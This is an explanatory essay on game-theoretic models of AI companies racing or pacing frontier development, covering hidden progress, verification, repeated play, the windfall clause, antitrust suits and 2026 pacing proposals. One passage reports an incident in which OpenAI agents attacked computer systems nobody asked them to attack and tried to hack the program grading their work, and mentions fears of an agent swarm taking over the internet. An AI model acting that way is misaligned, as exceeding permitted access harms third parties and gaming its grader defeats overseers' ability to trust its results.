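A steeper contest makes a firm's own progress more valuable and its rival's more harmful. If α rose to 120 percent and β to 100, the lower cutoff would stay at 10 percent, because the difference between α and β would not change, but the upper cutoff would rise to 60 percent. In this model, pacing is still possible under winner-take-all payoffs, but it depends on expectations over a much wider range of danger.

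### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. Real AI companies don't, because they keep new models private for weeks or months before release. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, during which its rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it builds.

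When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Their formula gives these limits for the example:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag, α = 60% and β = 40% | Longest lag, α = 120% and β = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| 12% | 8 months | 3 months |
| 15% | 20 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 44 months | 14 months |

The steeper contest cuts the tolerable lag by more than half in every row. Companies that believe the winner takes nearly everything would therefore need to see much more of each other's private work before they could rely on restraint.

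Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR. They assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a real company can use a hidden model for its own research, and the model may be dangerous during that time. Secrecy is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than these numbers suggest.

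### What makes an expectation credible

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in an assurance game, a promise is by itself weak evidence that a player will keep it. In the opening example, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it will promise to pace if that persuades its rival to pace.

#### Common knowledge

Two companies can also agree about the payoffs and still race. Suppose A and B both know that they are in the assurance game, but A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B believes racing alone has a payoff of 5. A company with that belief would race, so A can put the chance that B paces at no more than 60 percent. That is less than the two-thirds A needs in order to pace, so A races. A can also end up racing if it knows what B believes about the payoffs but thinks that B has doubts about what A believes.

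A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Public events create it better than private conversations, because everybody can see who else is watching. When Hassabis and Amodei told an audience in Davos that they would prefer a pause if everyone paused, each learned the other's stated preference and knew that the other had learned his. Askell and colleagues argue that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that misunderstandings are a particular danger between countries with different languages and cultures.

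The value of second place could become common knowledge too. If the runner-up published audited accounts showing that it was growing and profitable, founders and investors would all have the same evidence, and each would know the others had seen it. The structural biologists who overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them had no such figures.

#### Verification and penalties

Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. An evaluator with access to a company's computers could tell whether it had started a training run above an agreed size, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company was investing enough in safety. Askell and colleagues warn that a vague agreement may make it unclear what counts as a breach, leaving the other side with no clear violation to respond to.

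Penalties change the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose any company that races pays a fine of 2. Racing alone then yields 3, and racing together yields 0. A company does better by pacing if its rival paces, and no worse if its rival races. If an inspector catches only half of the violations, the fine must be 4 to have the same effect.

An industry can organise some of this itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

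#### Repeated dealings

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish racing without a regulator. Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, and each paces until the other races, then races forever. A company that races first gets 5 in that round and 2 in each later round, whereas it would get 4 in every round if both kept pacing. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the chance of another round is at least one-third. If racing alone brought 10, that chance would have to be at least 75 percent.

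Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for their own model without the lag. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms always prefer pacing together to racing together. The threat is believable because neither firm gains by slowing down alone once a race has started.

But restraint that depends on unforgiving punishment is fragile. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that someone mistakes an honest company for a cheat, restraint has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which can stop one error from setting off a cycle of distrust. They also caution that very fast progress could make the race more like a game played once, with no later rounds for punishment. If AI does most of the research, companies may have less time to use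 punishment when they need it most.

#### Investors' contracts

Investors could support either expectation. They could make pacing more credible by releasing money when an outside evaluator confirms that a company has kept to an agreed pace, rather than when revenue reaches a target, as some current contracts do. They could make second place worth more by promising to keep funding a company if it falls behind because it paused for safety. In the opening game, such a promise might raise the payoff from pacing alone from 0 to 1 and lower the trust the company needs from 67 to 50 percent.

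Rivals would have to see these terms, which companies usually keep secret, and believe that they will last. A company and its investor can cancel the contract if they both want to, and they may want to as soon as racing looks profitable. The terms would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the company's speed, such as a charity or a regulator, had to agree to any change.

### When more information increases the risk

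Better information about rivals can prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But in both their model and Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies that discover they are nearly tied cut more corners on safety.

This seems to conflict with the case for revealing internal progress. The difference is that companies in their model can't respond to what a rival does, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. News that a rival is keeping its promise helps sustain restraint, but news that the rival is only a few weeks behind may weaken it. An evaluator who reported only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace would reveal less about who was ahead, though some of that information would probably still leak.

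*Racing to Ruin* shows that even news about a rival's conduct can do harm. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm may be a type that never stops, and that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two reasonable firms will almost certainly stop. Between these levels, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, and faster news can remove the first. A firm that is supposed to stop on an agreed date may prefer to carry on until it sees the other stop, and the sooner it expects to find out, the less it loses by waiting.

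In their numerical example the danger is extreme, with a disaster after one year of racing on average, so a little trust goes a long way. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being reasonable:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping together is possible |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race |
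| Less than 7 months | Reasonable firms very probably stop |

A half-built monitoring system could therefore be worse than none. But this result depends on firms being unable to restart after stopping, so that a firm that stops loses out if its rival keeps going. A real company could pause for a month, see what its rivals had done, and resume.

### Companies outside the agreement

Each additional competitor makes it harder for a company to trust that all its rivals will hold back. Suppose the company needs to be two-thirds sure of this before it holds back itself. A single rival would need to be only 67 percent likely to hold back, but if there were four rivals deciding independently, each would need to be more than 90 percent likely to. The company could be far less sure than that about a new entrant with no record of keeping promises.

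Companies outside the agreement matter less while they are behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader goes slowly while the follower races to catch up. If Moonshot is about three months behind, the leading companies could stop for roughly that long before it caught up, and for longer if it relies on copying their new models. After that, the agreement would have to include Moonshot or end. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list global competition among the obstacles to a slowdown and report that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

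### Disagreement about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know and agree on the size of the hazard. Suppose instead that, in the example with cutoffs of 10 and 30 percent, A puts the hazard at 15 percent a year and B at 5. B thinks both companies would do better by racing, so it may refuse to pace even if it trusts A completely. Assurances from A won't change its mind, but evidence about the danger might. Askell and colleagues add that if cautious companies know their rivals are less worried, they expect less cooperation and more harm from being overtaken, so they have less reason to hold back.

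A conditional agreement could avoid some of this. The two companies might agree to pace only if a particular test showed a specific warning sign. B would give up little by agreeing, because it thinks the sign will probably never appear, while A would value the agreement because it thinks the sign probably will. They would still have to agree on the test, and Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests that this would be difficult, because passing the quick tests no longer settles whether a model is dangerous.

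### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to improve a product too quickly looks like one. On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies publicly backed a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop.

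*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked documents. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

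As the lawsuit shows, public statements that each company knows the others have heard are a good way to create common knowledge, but they can also be used as evidence of an agreement. American courts do not normally punish companies for independently making similar choices, even when each expects the others to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not show a conspiracy. Restraint based only on expectations is therefore legally safer than restraint based on a promise, but easier to abandon.

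Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law impedes joint safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

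These suspicions are reasonable, because companies that agree to develop more slowly could also save money, protect their market shares and charge more. An agreement that covers only dangerous capabilities and is checked by outsiders would be harder to use this way than a general promise to go slower. A government rule would avoid most of the legal problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other.

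### When a company expects to dominate

The threat of punishment deters a company from racing only if its rivals could still punish it after it won. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90 percent chance of another round, pacing is worth 40 in total, while racing alone once and then racing against a retaliating rival is worth 23, so a company has good reason to keep pacing. But the company may believe that racing alone would also give it a 10 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could punish it. Racing is then the better choice if the company values that advantage at more than 188, which is less than five times the value of pacing forever.

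Fear of domination also makes restraint harder to sustain. In the assurance game, a company that paces while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. If the company expected to lose its independence as well as its market, that payoff might fall to −20. It would then need to be 96 percent confident that its rival would pace too, up from 67 percent, and few rivals are that reliable.

Research on races between states reaches similar conclusions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up, but strong rivalry can make it cut corners. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side loses by leaving it. However, when technological leadership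 is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range.

Someone who expects domination may still slow down because they fear the technology itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states do this when they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. Someone who expects domination and thinks the danger is small does not have even that reason to hold back. An agreement could restrain them only if others could detect a violation and stop it before the violator benefited.

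## Pledges, accords and promises to share the prize

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project instead. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

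In the Armstrong model, a promise like this could help a great deal. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, its two followers have 0.95 and 0.7, and the harm from losing the race is 0.5. The leader can then keep a safety level of at most 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. If the nearest follower stops competing, the lead grows to 0.3 and the limit rises to 0.6. But the leader has to believe the promise before it can slow down.

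OpenAI gave its rivals little reason to believe its charter's pledge to help a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified, and in October 2024 it asked its investors not to fund Anthropic and four other companies. The charter also didn't say what OpenAI's shareholders would receive if the company helped a rival. The pledge therefore did nothing to make finishing second more valuable, and probably did little to change what rivals expected.

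### OpenAI's cap on returns

In 2019, OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Suppose a stake bought for $1 billion would be worth $60 billion if OpenAI shared the market with two rivals and $400 billion if it took the whole market. Total victory would gain the investor another $340 billion without a cap, but only $40 billion with it, because the stake couldn't be worth more than $100 billion. The cap made total victory less attractive to OpenAI's investors, but it gave nothing to a rival that came second and didn't apply to that rival's investors.

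The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, fast enough to double in four years. In May 2025 Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace capped returns with ordinary shares. He wrote that capped returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world of many great AGI companies. The restructuring that October gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company in place of its claim on profits above the cap.

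If Altman was right about the market, a cap of 100 times their investment would have cost the first investors little, because a company with strong rivals seldom earns anyone that much. Investors still used the terms of their funding to get the cap removed. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors may simply have wanted a company that could sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had planned lower caps for those who came later.

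### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader promise in 2020. Under their windfall clause, AI companies commit in advance to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this clause to the Armstrong model.

Let τ (tau) be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d* the fraction of its value that a company thinks it loses when money goes to the cause instead of to itself. A company that values a donated dollar at 75 cents has a *d* of 0.25. A safe win is then worth 1 − τ*d* to the winner. The loser gets some value from the donation as well, so its loss from losing, measured against the winner's payoff, falls from *e* to

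*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

The table applies this to a winner-take-all contest (*e* = 1) with a lead of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.25.

| Share of the prize pledged | Loss from losing | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 84% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

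The leader does best by pledging 84 percent of the prize. It is then certain to win safely, whereas without the clause it had an 80 percent chance of disaster. A larger pledge would give away more without adding any safety.

These gains depend on how much the companies value the donations. If they place no value on them, *d* is 1 and the formula gives *e* again. The clause then shrinks the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion, so it gives neither company a reason to be safer. Investors who care only about their return also place no value on donations. Anthropic's investors, for example, would earn nothing from a hospital that OpenAI paid for. Paying the loser directly would work better for these investors. If the winner gave 25 percent of the prize to its rival, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.3 even if neither company valued charity. But competition authorities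 might see such a deal as a cartel.

Companies also have to be willing to join. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company loses by signing first. In the example, the leader gains from some version of the clause as long as it values a donated dollar at more than 17 cents. Even if only the leader pledged half of the prize, its safety limit would rise to 0.32, nearly as high as if both companies had pledged.

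Bova and colleagues consider the promise credible because companies rarely want to leave the clause once they learn who is ahead. Their argument covers companies still in the race, but a company that has already won has no more safety to gain from the clause and would be richer without it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause is therefore least reliable if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is the outcome rivals fear most.

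Some founders have made similar personal pledges. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. They own about 13 percent of the company, so the pledge covers roughly a tenth of its value. It doesn't bind the other shareholders.

### Calls for pacing in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers that called for a global slowdown in frontier AI. Anthropic's was *When AI builds itself*. A company gives up nothing by making such a call until others agree to it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) points out that both companies also released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public in the same fortnight.

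In July employees made their own appeal in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures that month. It describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but they don't ask their employers to slow down.

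The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Another signer, Stephanie Chan of Google, named Demis Hassabis among the leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down, as he did in Davos.

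The letter probably changed what companies believed about each other. After July, an executive could no longer easily assume that a rival's senior researchers all wanted to go as fast as possible. But most signers don't decide when their company releases a model.

#### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

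He also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models can teach them enough that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have, without halting training.

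| Step | Who has to act | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | Anthropic had committed to it alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Six companies had agreed to meet about standards, but not to limit speed |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety |

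Anthropic offered to let others watch it, but not to be the first to slow down. The offer is still useful because a pacing agreement would need evaluators who could tell whether a company was keeping to it. The third step looked distant within three weeks, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk also backed the proposal, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Altman also called an IPO "ill-advised" for now, putting OpenAI's off until at least 2027. A company without public shareholders may find it easier to delay a model. But OpenAI still needed investors, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private ones.

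Anthropic had agreed to spend $517 billion on computing in the 11 months to August, Randall reports. This suggests that Anthropic was not planning for a long period of slow growth, but it doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since the same chips can serve customers or run safety research.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition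 had been met.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not enough. Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

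### Does a slowdown protect the leader?

A company that is ahead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits among Anthropic's employees, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares such evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud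 scandal.

The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is harder to support. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block any model that failed, including Anthropic's, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The threshold would also spare small newcomers most of the cost.

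Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on the rule. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If every company must work at half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and the leader has twice as long to win customers with the better model. If no company may pass a set level of capability until safety work catches up, the leader has to wait at that level and loses its lead when the follower arrives six months later. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to this second rule. Amodei writes that pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but the "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" he asks for could mean either rule, so critics have good reason to ask which one he has in mind.

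### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

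- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

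The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed, though it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Supporters of the accord argue that it makes companies answerable for safety without holding them back. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Huang, who said that "safety is how trust is earned". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Another argument for the accord is that a company alone in paying for audits puts itself at a competitive disadvantage,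 whereas the signatories are all asked to pay. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord does little to change what companies expect of each other. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so companies can't use the audits to tell whether their rivals have become more careful. The regular meetings might help more, if companies use them to show each other what they do. The accord also doesn't change the value of coming second.

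#### What audits can do in Gan's model

Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety research or do it better. The next table compares these effects with a rule that binds every company's research share but may delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months.

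| Change from the baseline | Computing power spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share doubled, from 5% to 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |

In the second and third rows, companies again offset part of the benefit by going faster. If they had kept their research share at 50 percent, more productive safety research would have cut the risk to 63 percent. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but companies would still go faster in response. Gan doesn't think a voluntary pledge on speed would work either, because each company would gain by breaking it.

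In this model, a year's delay lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, which fits Amodei's view that a year or two would be very valuable. The risk is still 47 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule without a time limit, which fits Lifland's view that the delay would be far from enough. This is not independent support for Lifland, because Gan's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

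The model calculates the consequences of an assumed change in safety spending, so it can't show whether the accord's audits would change that spending. Because it uses average hazards, it also leaves out the chance that an outside auditor finds a specific fault that would have caused a disaster.

### Promises that investors could believe

Investors lose much more if their company slows down alone than if its rivals slow down too. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and two companies are equally likely to come first. Company A is then worth 70. If A alone delays by three months, its chance of coming first might fall to 20 percent, and at a required return of 15 percent a year, it would be worth about 50. If both companies delay, A still has an even chance and is worth about 68, because its owners lose only the cost of waiting.

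An investor who thinks the rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping to a joint slowdown values the stake at about 66. At 50 percent, the value falls to 59. So most of what A's owners stand to lose depends on whether they believe the rival will comply, and A can't settle that by making a promise of its own.

A law with penalties would give them better grounds for this belief than a pledge does, if inspectors could detect violations. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably estimate how much computing power a company has. Finding out how the company uses it is harder, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train a stronger model or do safety research. Gan's common rule limits only the research share, so enforcing it would require records from inside the data centre or evaluators who could see what was running.

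New computing contracts could make a slowdown cheaper by suspending a company's minimum payments when a regulator has ordered the slowdown or an outside evaluator has confirmed it. Suppliers would charge for such a clause, and investors could infer from its price how likely the suppliers thought a slowdown was. A company could also write a limit on returns into its shares, but OpenAI's cap lasted only until investors wanted it removed and the non-profit accepted a replacement.

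By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, as Transformer (2026) reports in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would do about speed:

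| Proposal | Main differences | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Little direct effect on speed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Could delay releases, but not necessarily a company's own use of a model for research |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could slow every American company at once |

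Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule. Its liability provision would also make companies pay for some of the harm they can otherwise ignore because of the hazard externality. The act would not bind Chinese developers, and none of the proposals would make second place more valuable.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need either the signature of a president who has resisted new AI safety rules or enough votes to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers before then, in 2027.
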